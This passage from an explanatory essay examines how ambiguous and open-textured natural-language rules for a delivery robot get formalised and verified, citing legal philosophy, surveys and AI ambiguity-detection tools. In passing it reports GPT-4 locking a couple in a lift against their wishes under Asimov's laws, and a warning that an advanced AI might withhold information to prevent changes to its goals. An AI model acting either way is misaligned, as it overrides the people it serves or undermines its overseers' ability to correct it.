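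P and Q are Delphi's probabilities after each answer, and the sums run over bad, OK and good. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical judgements to 1 for completely opposed ones. Suppose a robot crossed a solid line and the question is why. If the answer is "to avoid a fallen cyclist", the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If it is "to save time", they might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.45, whereas asking what colour the robot was would score close to 0.

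To get the program started, Pyatkin and colleagues showed each of 6,425 situations to five people, who each wrote a question. Two or more of them wrote exactly the same question in only a tenth of the situations. The researchers then tested the finished program on 500 situations by asking people whether they could think of one answer to its question that would support their initial judgement and another that would reverse it. The program's questions scored 0.44 out of 1, and those from a version without the reward scored 0.34. Questions generated to begin with "why" scored 0.37, so an engineer with no special software could get much of the benefit by asking "why".

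Another version generated many questions and picked the one with the greatest divergence. It changed Delphi's verdict more often than ClarifyDelphi did, in 33 per cent of cases against 25, yet scored only 0.35 with people. Delphi's judgements are therefore an imperfect guide to what would change a person's mind. Most of the people who supplied the training data lived in the United States. The reward also does not depend on how likely an answer is, so a question can score well because of a very rare exception.

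Pyatkin and colleagues limit a conversation to three questions, partly because the program gets worse at merging the answers into one sentence as they add up, and partly because the first two questions usually bring out the most important circumstances. Three questions may be enough to judge one action that has already happened, but a safety rule has to cover every future trace, including cases that no one could have listed.

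Some later work generates circumstances or tests models on them instead of asking people about them. Rao and colleagues, who include several of ClarifyDelphi's developers, generate the circumstances directly. *MoReBench* (2025) lets its rubric writers reward a model for identifying "important defeaters", which are conditions that would change the reasoning. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests models on changes of context that are known to reverse people's judgements. Other question generators focus on a sentence's wording, and the wording of "never cross the solid line" would raise no doubts. Finding the exception for the cyclist requires asking the resident what could make it right for the robot to cross.

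## Cases nobody foresaw when the rule was written

The resident who left fallen cyclists out of his rule knew what he wanted the robot to do about them, and would have said so if asked one good question. In other cases, he has no answer to give yet. Suppose the residents demand that the robot wait for any pedestrian in its path. Two years later, a woman who cannot leave her bed starts sending a walking machine to the shops. She steers it from home, and sees and speaks through it. When the delivery robot meets this machine on a narrow pavement, nobody in the town has ever had to decide whether it counts as a pedestrian.

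Philosophers use the term "open texture" to mean that a case can always arise for which nobody has settled what a word or rule means. Unlike vagueness or an unstated exception, open texture involves cases that the resident could not have told an engineer about beforehand, because nobody had foreseen them.

| Problem | Demand | Case | If someone had asked the resident in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
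| Vagueness | The robot must not come too close to anyone. | It passes someone at 1.2 metres. | He knows such cases well but hesitates over where to draw the line. |
| Unstated exception | The robot must never cross the solid line. | A cyclist falls in front of it. | He answers at once that it should swerve. |
| Open texture | The robot must wait for pedestrians. | It meets a walking machine that a woman steers from her bed. | He has to make a new decision. |

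An engineer can deal with "too close" by choosing a cut-off, and with the solid line by adding an exception. But she could measure everything about the walking machine and still not know whether to call it a pedestrian.

The formula does not show what counts as a "pedestrian". If the engineer has defined the word as a human body on foot, the machine is not a pedestrian, and the robot may push past it. The proof is still correct, although nobody decided that the robot should behave this way.

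### Waismann's cat and Hart's park

In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert traces the idea of open texture to *Verifiability*, a 1945 paper by Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher and former member of the Vienna Circle. Waismann's German term means "porosity of concepts", and according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), his colleague William Kneale suggested the English term. Waismann imagined a creature that looked and purred like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. The ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't determine whether this creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

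The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he adopted Waismann's term "open texture" and added that people who make a rule cannot foresee every case and have not fully settled their aims. The makers of the park rule have decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but they will not have weighed quiet against a child's fun until a child turns up with an electric toy car.

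Lon Fuller of Harvard denied that even the core meaning of a rule was settled. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, yet Fuller thought the rule obviously wasn't meant for it. He also considered a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off sitting upright at three in the morning, waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the first has slept, but the law seems to be aimed at the second. Fuller held that we generally look for the objective of a whole provision instead of asking what each word normally covers.

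Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. The memorial truck doesn't prove this. It is a troubling case because "vehicle" clearly covers it, yet banning it seems silly. Someone on Hart's side can accept that the rule forbids the memorial and tell the council to amend it. Fuller's claim is easier to defend if he means that real people, including judges, do consider a rule's purpose, which researchers can test.

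Engineers can't simply follow Fuller's advice, because they would have to write the rule's purpose as a formula too. They could replace "no vehicles" with "nothing that endangers visitors or disturbs their peace", which would allow the memorial. But they would then have to ground "endangers" and "disturbs", which also have an open texture.

### Can a finite list of questions settle a rule?

Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises Waismann's argument that no set of rules can determine how a term applies in every possible situation, because we cannot envisage them all. The same argument works for questions. A question describes a case by some of its features, and the answer covers other cases only if they don't differ in some further way that matters. However many questions an engineer asks, there can always be another case that does, like a shopper whose body is at home in bed.

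*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The pavement case raises both. The robot may not know whether anybody is steering the machine, and a radio signal or better sensors could settle that. But even if the robot knew everything about the machine and the woman, someone would still have to decide whether "pedestrian" includes her.

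The argument also assumes an unlimited supply of new cases, but a world model may have only finitely many states. Suppose the model describes each moment with 20 yes-or-no variables, such as whether something is in the robot's path and whether it is human. The model then has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. If the rule concerns only single moments, a resident could settle it by answering one question about each state. At ten seconds per question and eight hours a day, this would take 364 days.

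For a rule about sequences of ten moments, there are about 10⁶⁰ traces to consider. If traces can be of any length, no finite number of yes-or-no answers can single out one rule from all conceivable rules. A finite number can be enough if the engineers consider only formulas up to a certain length, because there are finitely many of those. So the argument fails within a finite model, at least in principle. Hart granted this in 1961, when he wrote that if the world had only a finite number of features and we knew them all, we could make rules for every possibility in advance.

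The difficulty then moves into the choice of model. Suppose the residents, having thought about it, would want the robot to wait for the woman's machine but not for an unmanned one that a shop sends out on errands. Let m be the function that assigns each real situation the state that represents it in the model. If the model has no variable for whether somebody is steering, both machines are just upright moving objects:

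> m(woman's machine in the path) = m(shop's machine in the path)

Any formula written in terms of the model must treat the two situations alike, so it gets one of them wrong, whatever the residents answered. Adding a variable for the person steering fixes this, but it doubles the number of states and may require new questions. If a call-centre worker later starts steering machines for forty customers at once, the engineers will need another variable.

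This shows that a further troublesome case is always possible, but not that it is likely. A finite model might work for years in a locked warehouse that handles ten kinds of box, but new kinds of things keep arriving on a public street, including the delivery robot. If the town's park has an old sign that bans vehicles, whoever painted it probably never wondered whether the ban covered a wheeled machine with no driver.

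### Do people follow the text or the purpose?

Experimental philosophers have tested Hart and Fuller's dispute on the public. In one survey, 272 volunteers read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after a customer's dog ran around and barked, with the stated purpose of preventing nuisance to customers. Of the volunteers, 97 per cent thought that bringing in another badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 7 per cent thought that bringing in a goldfish did. They split almost evenly over a guide dog, with 48 per cent saying that it broke the rule.

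A second survey asked 200 volunteers about four rules and systematically separated violations of each rule's text from violations of its purpose. In one example, a man bans shoes in his flat to keep it clean. A guest in brand-new shoes violates only the text, while a guest with muddy bare feet violates only the purpose. Across the four rules, the estimated probability that a participant would see a violation was 62 per cent when only the text was violated and 22 per cent when only the purpose was.

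Although that result seems to support Hart, it depended on how the researchers asked the question. In a later experiment, 364 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether someone had broken a rule.

| Also asked whether the person was morally to blame? | Only the text violated | Only the purpose violated |
|---|---|---|
| No | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Yes | 4.58 | 3.45 |

The researchers think this happens because people who can express blame in a separate answer take the question about the rule to be about its wording. This is a warning for anyone who designs a questionnaire for residents. Awad and colleagues found no such effect when people rated consequences before judging queue-jumpers, but they asked whether jumping the queue was acceptable, not whether it broke the rule. The volunteers in the text-and-purpose surveys were also young on average, and the researchers recruited them through social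 media.

A much larger project, reported in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022), found a similar preference for the text in studies with 5,794 participants in total, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios, a law meant to prevent accidents that punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates only the text, and one who has taken ecstasy violates only the purpose. People mostly went by the text, though how strongly varied a lot between countries. Legal experts went by it more than lay people.

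Hannikainen and colleagues also had pairs of people play a game in which they gained by giving matching answers but could not communicate. This made them stick more closely to the rule's literal meaning, probably because two strangers can both read a rule's words even if they disagree about its purpose or about whether somebody deserves punishment. People in a town who disagree about such things have the same reason to prefer a clearly worded rule.

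People sometimes disagree even about simple cases. *Rule is a dual character concept* (da Franca Couto Fernandes de Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen, 2023) reports that when someone violates a rule's text but is not to blame, about half of participants say the person broke the rule and the rest say the person did not.

The survey participants judged what counts as breaking a rule, but an engineer needs to know what the robot should do. A diner can think that a guide dog breaks the restaurant's rule and still want the owner to let it in. Residents may therefore not want robots to follow the text as often as these participants did.

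### Language models as judges

Developers already use written rules to train language models. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, a model judges responses against a list of principles, and its judgements become training data. The people who write the principles cannot foresee most of the conversations the model will have. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple then asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, and let them out only after hearing that some time had passed.

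To measure how much interpretations differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. Five open models judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent. One requires a response to make clear that everyone has a right to equality, fair treatment and freedom from discrimination, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

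Counting a conversation as disputed when even one of five judges dissents is a sensitive measure. If each judge independently departed from a common verdict only 13 per cent of the time, about half of the conversations would have at least one dissenter, because 1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50. Rewording the rules may also have increased the disagreement. The original principles were used to choose the better of two responses, but the adapted ones are absolute requirements. A good answer about a spreadsheet contains nothing about universal equality, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether it breaks the rule on equality or the rule doesn't apply.

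For the five rules with the most disagreement, the researchers extended the test to 5,000 conversations and tried telling the judges how to interpret. They wrote 12 instructions based on principles that courts use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

> D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges who think the response complies. D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. On all five rules, average disagreement was highest or nearly highest without any instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement about "minimize assumptions about the user", but only a few reduced it for "humanity's benefit".

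Allowing fewer interpretive strategies can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in theory it never should. If ten of twelve strategies lead to "yes" and two to "no", the disagreement D is 0.65. Keeping both "no" strategies but only two of the "yes" strategies raises D to 1. A town that tells its interpreters how to read a rule should therefore check whether this reduces their disagreement.

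They also had a model rewrite five rules until a single judge reached nearly the same verdict under all 12 instructions. For "minimize overall threats to humanity", the entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Another rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning them. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a reply that says nothing about torture can satisfy the new rule and violate the old one. The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgements may still not match what the rule's author intended.

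### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the ideal of a complete contract, which would specify what each party gets in every possible state of the world. Hardly any real contract comes close. When two people agree to "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200," neither expects delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, though the agreement mentions neither case.

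Some gaps exist because the parties didn't think of a case, or because covering it would have cost too much. Others concern facts that a court could not verify. The parties may also leave wording open on purpose, or one of them may keep quiet to gain an advantage. For example, a robot company that plans to sell its street footage to insurers has good reason not to mention this while the residents are writing their rule about cameras.

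Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for reasons similar to those that leave contracts incomplete, and call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Incomplete contracts still work fairly well because customs and courts supply the missing terms. They therefore want AI systems to learn to fill gaps the way people do. That would not help a verifier, which has no custom about hurricanes to fall back on and allows whatever the formula doesn't forbid.

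### What to do when the case arrives

A town can prepare for unforeseen cases without knowing what they will be. The simplest precaution is to have the robot stop when its sensors detect something that its world model does not allow. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) mentions a related proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which gives an AI system a large penalty for having a big impact of any kind. But stopping can cause harm, as it did when the cyclist hit the stationary robot. It can also be a nuisance. If 2 per cent of trips involve something unfamiliar, a fleet of 100 robots each making 50 deliveries a day will stop 100 times a day. And the walking machine may not trigger a stop, because the sensors register it as an ordinary moving object.

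The robot could instead ask a human operator, who can look at the actual case rather than imagine it. But if the operator takes ten seconds to respond, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second will travel 15 metres before getting an answer. Asking therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to enter a courtyard with an unfamiliar sign on the gate. Answering 100 calls a day at five minutes each would also take more than eight hours of somebody's time. Two operators might treat the woman's machine differently, and neither has special authority to decide what the residents meant.

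An official interpreter would have that authority. Parties to a contract sometimes deliberately leave gaps for a judge or arbitrator to fill, because that person will know more when a dispute arises than they did at the start. A town could appoint a panel and require the company to follow its rulings. But the panel would usually hear about a case only after something had gone wrong, and its rulings would depend on who sat on it. Since legal experts favour the text more than lay people do, a panel of lawyers might interpret "pedestrian" more literally than the residents would. A language model would be faster and cheaper, but the disagreements He and colleagues found suggest the outcome could depend on which model is used. They point out that courts make interpretation more consistent by following earlier decisions and allowing appeals. A panel could do both, but an engineer would still have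 to translate each ruling into a formula.

The town can also revise the rule on a schedule, much as contracting parties plan to renegotiate once they know more. With a review every January, a problem that first appears on a random day goes unaddressed for six months on average, and every robot in the fleet may repeat the mistake until then. Each new formula needs a new proof, and a new variable in the world model may require redoing old ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a more advanced AI system might foresee a change to its goals and withhold information to prevent it. A company that expects a stricter rule has a similar motive to under-report awkward cases.

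The town could use all of these measures in turn for the walking machine. The robot would stop and call an operator, who would tell it to wait. The panel would later rule that a person steering such a machine counts as a pedestrian, and the engineers would add a variable for it at the next review. But all of this depends on the robot stopping. If its sensors register nothing unusual, it will push past, and the town will learn of the case only if the woman complains.

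## How software detects several readings

Many of the residents' sentences have several readings from the start, and software can find some of them, though no program could have warned the town about the walking machine before anyone built one. The usual method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random. If a model translates a sentence with two readings into a formula ten times, both readings will often appear among the results.

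### Translate, group and measure

Take the demand that the robot must stop for pedestrians and cyclists on the crossing. The engineer first gives the model a fixed list of variables, so that every translation uses the same names. Ped means that there is a pedestrian ahead of the robot, PedX that there is one on the crossing, and CycX that there is a cyclist on the crossing. The symbol ∨ means "or". Suppose the ten translations fall into three groups:

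| Translations | Formula | When the robot must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | G ((PedX ∨ CycX) → Stopped) | Whenever anyone is on the crossing |
| 3 | G ((Ped ∨ CycX) → Stopped) | For any pedestrian ahead, and for cyclists on the crossing |
| 1 | G ((PedX ∧ CycX) → Stopped) | Only when a pedestrian and a cyclist are on the crossing together |

Formulas in the same group may look different. One of the six might be G (¬Stopped → (¬PedX ∧ ¬CycX)), which means that whenever the robot is not stopped, nobody is on the crossing. To check whether two formulas express the same rule, the engineer has a solver look for a situation that one allows and the other forbids. If there is none, both go into the same group. The solver also needs background facts, for instance that a pedestrian on the crossing is a pedestrian ahead (PedX → Ped). Otherwise it may report situations that could never occur on a street.

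The engineer can then measure the spread with entropy, where p is the share of translations in each group:

> H = −Σ p log₂ p = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

The result would be 0 if all ten translations were equivalent and 3.3 if no two were. Entropy is a crude measure, though. An even split between two readings scores 1 bit, less than the 1.3 here, although many engineers would worry about it more. Entropy also doesn't distinguish readings from mistakes. For example, the third formula would let the robot run over a pedestrian who crosses alone, which hardly anyone who made this demand would mean.

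A rare reading is also easier to miss with fewer translations. If a model produces a certain reading one time in ten, that reading will be missing from a set of ten translations 35 per cent of the time and from a set of five 59 per cent of the time.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, compared five translations of each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas. For twelve requirements, the formulas were not all equivalent. They often differed at a boundary. One requirement covered blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another "200 to 400 mL/min", so the translations differed on how to treat a flow of exactly 200. A solver found such values automatically.

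Their program then had the model rewrite all 12 requirements until the five translations of each were equivalent, and only afterwards showed the user the text. This removed the disagreement without anyone finding out what the people who wrote the requirements wanted. A user can still edit the new wording, but it no longer looks as if there is anything to decide.

A fixed list of variables can also hide an ambiguity. If the list contains Touches but nothing about risk, all ten translations of "the robot must not endanger anyone" may be the contact formula, which would make the entropy zero. The formal language can hide an ambiguity too. Hall and Eiers used formulas that describe only the machine's current state, so they had to approximate requirements such as the blood pump stopping and staying stopped. An engineer using such a language could not distinguish keeping some exit clear at each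 moment from keeping one particular exit clear all day.

Some programs compare the translations in English instead. *ClarifySTL* (2026) turns the formulas back into sentences and uses a language model to look for differences. Hall and Eiers used a related check, in which a model turns a formula into English and then back into a formula. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. But passing is weak evidence that a requirement was clear, because the English version spells out whichever reading the model has already chosen.

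### The largest group can be the wrong one

Picking the largest group of formulas is risky. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) shows why with a rule from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, where the two did the work. The rule requires logging for all methods in a certain part of a web service. A method is a type of request that the service accepts. Ten translations of the rule fell into groups of four, three, two and one, an entropy of 1.85 bits. Under the largest group's reading, if the service has any methods, each must have logging. A service with no methods configured therefore passes, just as the rule about red lights cannot be broken while the light is green. The group of three also required at least one method, which was the intended reading because Amazon treats a service without logging as a violation.

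Acar and Goldweber therefore arrange the formulas by strength. For the crossing, the any-pedestrian formula is the strongest, because a robot that obeys it also obeys the other two. Next comes the formula about anyone on the crossing, and the one that needs a pedestrian and a cyclist together is the weakest. Their program searches this order in both directions:

- Starting from the strongest formula, it asks a language model whether the extra behaviour that the next formula allows would still satisfy the sentence.
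- Starting from the weakest, it asks whether the sentence requires what the next formula adds.

Suppose the model answers that the robot must certainly stop for a pedestrian who is alone on the crossing, but that nothing settles whether it must stop for one on the pavement. The downward search then ends at the any-pedestrian formula and the upward search at the anyone-on-the-crossing formula. Between them lies what Acar and Goldweber call the ambiguity residue:

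> G ((PedX ∨ CycX) → Stopped) ∧ ¬G ((Ped ∨ CycX) → Stopped)

This describes a robot that stops for everyone on the crossing but at some point drives past a pedestrian who isn't on it. An entropy of 1.3 bits shows only that the translations differ, but the residue shows the engineer what to ask the residents about.

They tested the method on 64 Amazon rules. For 44 of them, all the translations were equivalent. For the other 20, picking the largest group gave a formula that was too weak in five cases, while the strongest-first search gave a safe formula every time. The order by strength seems to matter a lot. When the same model judged each formula as a whole, without the order, it chose an unsafe formula in five cases and rejected every formula in six. In a larger test on 152 statements, the search made some unsafe choices. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three, but they inspected only the cases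 a language model had flagged, so there may be more.

The two tests also show how much the measured ambiguity depends on the set-up. In the first, 31 per cent of the rules produced more than one group. In the second, 86 per cent did, partly because the prompt asked for ten distinct translations. The second test also included altered versions of the rules and gave the model no background information, so the prompt alone may not explain the increase. An engineer who reports that a demand scored 1.3 bits should therefore say how she got the translations.

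### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon already sells a service that compares translations in this way. A customer uploads a document, such as a company's rules on parental leave, and the service turns it into formulas. When a chatbot answers a question about parental leave, the service also translates the question and answer, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

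*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service guards against mistranslation by having several language models translate the same text. Each resulting claim gets a confidence score, roughly the share of models whose translations support it. In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a visitor that she can't afford a park's entrance fee. If two of three models translate this as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the first claim scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, the service requires all three models to agree.

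Below the threshold, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous. According to AWS's customer guide *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the report contains up to two competing interpretations and up to two scenarios in which they differ. The customer can then improve the variable descriptions, merge overlapping variables, or ask the writer what the text meant. The customer can also lower the threshold, though AWS warns that this increases the risk of incorrect results.

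Amazon's own test shows what the agreement requirement achieves and what it costs:

| | One translation | Three that must all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answers that follow from the rules | 317 of 1,131 | 169 of 1,131 |
| Approved answers that do not follow | 27 of 558 | 10 of 558 |

Wrong approvals fell by almost two-thirds, but correct approvals fell by nearly half. An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent for a single translation. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. Of the 179 answers that the three models approved, 5.6 per cent were wrong. Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy in the title of its launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's *Automated Reasoning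 policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* later applied that figure to unambiguous translations, so it is little guide to accuracy on sentences with several readings.

The service also uses its several translators on the chatbot's answers, but a town would mainly want them for the rules. A language model translates the rules document piece by piece, and experts can then inspect the result in structured English and test it on examples.

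In June 2026, Amazon added a tool that automatically refines variable descriptions and type definitions for customers who get many ambiguous results (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This makes sense when the vocabulary causes the ambiguity. If a policy contains both tenureMonths and monthsOfService, two models may pick different variables for a sentence that every employee understands the same way.

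If the sentence itself has two readings, the same repair can do harm. Suppose the tool changes the description of PedX to "use this whenever a rule mentions pedestrians and a crossing". All the models will then choose the formula about people on the crossing, and the warning will disappear. Amazon's customers approve proposed changes before they take effect, but here the customer would be the robot company, and the residents would never learn that the rule had two readings.

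### When translators agree and people do not

The most serious weakness of these methods is that models can all give the same reading while people are divided. Hall and Eiers note that a model tends to resolve an ambiguity with the most common reading in its training data. Suppose 55 per cent of residents think the robot must stop only for people on the crossing, and 45 per cent think it must stop for every pedestrian. If the model always produces the first reading, the entropy of its translations is 0, while the entropy of the residents' readings is 0.99 bits. Generating more translations hardly helps, because if the second reading turns up once in a thousand translations, a hundred translations will miss it 90 per cent of the time.

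Using models from different companies helps only if the models tend to interpret rules differently, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made the same default guess about "not" in the circular rules described earlier. Acar and Goldweber used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, both to write the formulas and to judge them. Their program also assumes that the strongest formulas it receives are strong enough, so when all ten translations are equivalent, it accepts the result. They report accuracy only for the 20 rules whose translations were not all equivalent, so their results don't show how often the translations of the other 44 were all wrong.

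One approach is to simulate readers with different levels of expertise. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) gives models background documents suited to novices, intermediates or experts, and flags requirements that the models then interpret differently. This might reveal that "near the crossing" has a technical meaning for road engineers. But the program then rewrites the requirement using the experts' documents, and a requirements analyst approves the result. If a resident made the demand, the resident's reading should usually take priority over an engineer's.

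Clark and Katz instead derive the readings from grammar, so that the list doesn't depend on which ones a model happens to produce. Their program also reports separately when its grammatical analysis is incomplete or the solver reaches no result, rather than treating either as proof that a translation is wrong. However, the list can include readings that no speaker intends, as with "Some exits are not blocked".

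People are quite good at recognising readings once they see them. The sentence about the banned novel comes from AmbiEnt, Liu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark of 1,645 sentence pairs. People disagreed about its other ambiguous pairs too. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.67 once the researchers had spelled out each reading. When people were shown the possible readings, an average of 93.7 per cent accepted all the correct ones.

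GPT-4, the best model in that study, wrote acceptable versions of the separate readings only 32 per cent of the time, whereas 90 per cent of the benchmark's own versions were acceptable. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but the findings about people still apply. They suggest that an engineer will learn more by showing residents two possible readings than by asking whether a sentence is ambiguous.

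### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A language model that notices two readings could ask which one the resident meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models do this. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Ten models first answered the questions and then, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows results for five of the models when they had no background documents.

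| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

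GPT-4o recognised four-fifths of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only one in 200. All ten models asked for clarification on between 0.2 and 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages mostly reduced this rate further.

Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect more ambiguity than their responses show. But GPT-4o also called 62 per cent of the clear questions ambiguous, which makes that ability look less impressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. The models were therefore poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and they hardly ever asked for clarification.

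Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards answers that people rate as helpful. Their prompts also told the models to answer the questions, which may have discouraged them from asking their own. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently, but an engineer shouldn't rely on them to ask. Her program can compare the translations and send the residents a question whenever they differ.

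### Ambiguity relative to a model

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (October 2026) propose that ambiguity should depend partly on the model. Their example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", has at least two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the number of correct answers the question's world ambiguity. Its model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model has learned, which is one for a model that has learned only about the 2016 film.

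To estimate model ambiguity, their program prompts a model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a more precise question, such as who voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and then answers that question several times. The program keeps an answer only if the model gives it consistently. If the program keeps no answers, the model should decline to answer. If it keeps one, the model should give that answer, and if it keeps more, the model should ask which one the user meant.

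Tang and colleagues tested newer models than Su and Cardie did, including GPT-5.5. Their method recovered the sets of known answers most accurately in seven of 12 combinations of models and datasets, but it wasn't always the best choice for strong models. With GPT-5.5, an older method scored 78 out of 100 on a carefully checked set of 100 questions, while theirs scored 69. Larger models could give more of the correct answers, but even the strongest could give substantially fewer than existed. Tang and colleagues also had the models choose between answering, asking a clarifying question and declining, but they told the models when to ask, so the results don't show how often current models ask unprompted.

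The distinction helps interpret the earlier results, because repeated translation measures something close to model ambiguity. It finds the readings that a model is likely to produce, which may be fewer than the residents have in mind. But the rule for when to ask suits trivia better than safety demands. A model that has information about only one of the two films can still answer correctly for that film. If a model can produce only one formula for the crossing, it follows the same rule and writes that formula without asking, even if half the town wants the robot to stop for people on the pavement.

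## Questions about the wording

If translations of a demand differ, the obvious remedy is to ask the person what the words meant. The program in *ClarifySTL* does this in repeated rounds. It translates requirements into Signal Temporal Logic, which adds measured quantities and time windows to the notation used so far. For example, G[0,30] (speed < 0.5) means that the speed stays below 0.5 for 30 seconds from the moment to which the formula applies.

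The program's developers use "vagueness" mostly for missing information, such as a number or a time limit, but also for words like "soon". The program deals with vagueness before it looks for ambiguity.

### One requirement from start to finish

The paper's worked example concerns two unnamed signals, x₁ and x₂. To make it concrete, let x₁ be the number of people per square metre around the delivery robot and x₂ the robot's speed in metres per second. The requirement then covers the period from 10 to 150 seconds into a trip. If the crowding exceeds 0.2 in that period, the speed "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The program handles it like this:

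1. A small language model, trained as a detector, reports that a number is missing.
2. GPT-4o asks, "What specific value should signal x2 decrease?" The user answers 0.5.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the requirement to include the answer, and the detector checks the new version. This repeats until the detector finds nothing missing.
4. A second detector reports that the sentence is ambiguous.
5. GPT-4o translates the sentence into several formulas, with some randomness, and translates each formula back into English. It then lists where these descriptions differ from each other and from the original.
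6. From this list, GPT-4o writes a question about when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers that they begin the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2.
7. GPT-4o adds this to the requirement and the second detector checks it. Once that detector is satisfied, a language model translates the final text into a formula.

On one dataset, the process took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement.

Step 5 helps GPT-4o ask about the right part of the sentence. According to three judges who knew the logic, 94.6 per cent of its questions did so when it compared the English descriptions, but only 67.1 per cent did when it compared the formulas directly. With a plain prompt and no formulas, the figure was 45.6 per cent.

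This back-translation also makes mistakes. GPT-4o's descriptions preserved the overall meaning of the formula in 95.2 per cent of cases, so if errors are independent, about 14 per cent of sets of three descriptions contain at least one wrong one. This seems to do little damage, since mixing faulty candidates in with reasonable ones reduced the share of well-aimed questions only from 95.1 to 94.3 per cent.

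The questions improved as the number of candidate formulas rose to three, hardly improved beyond that, and got worse when there were too many candidates. But three candidates will usually miss a rare reading, and the program can't ask about a reading it never produced.

### A correct answer and a wrong formula

The worked example ends with this formula:

> F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

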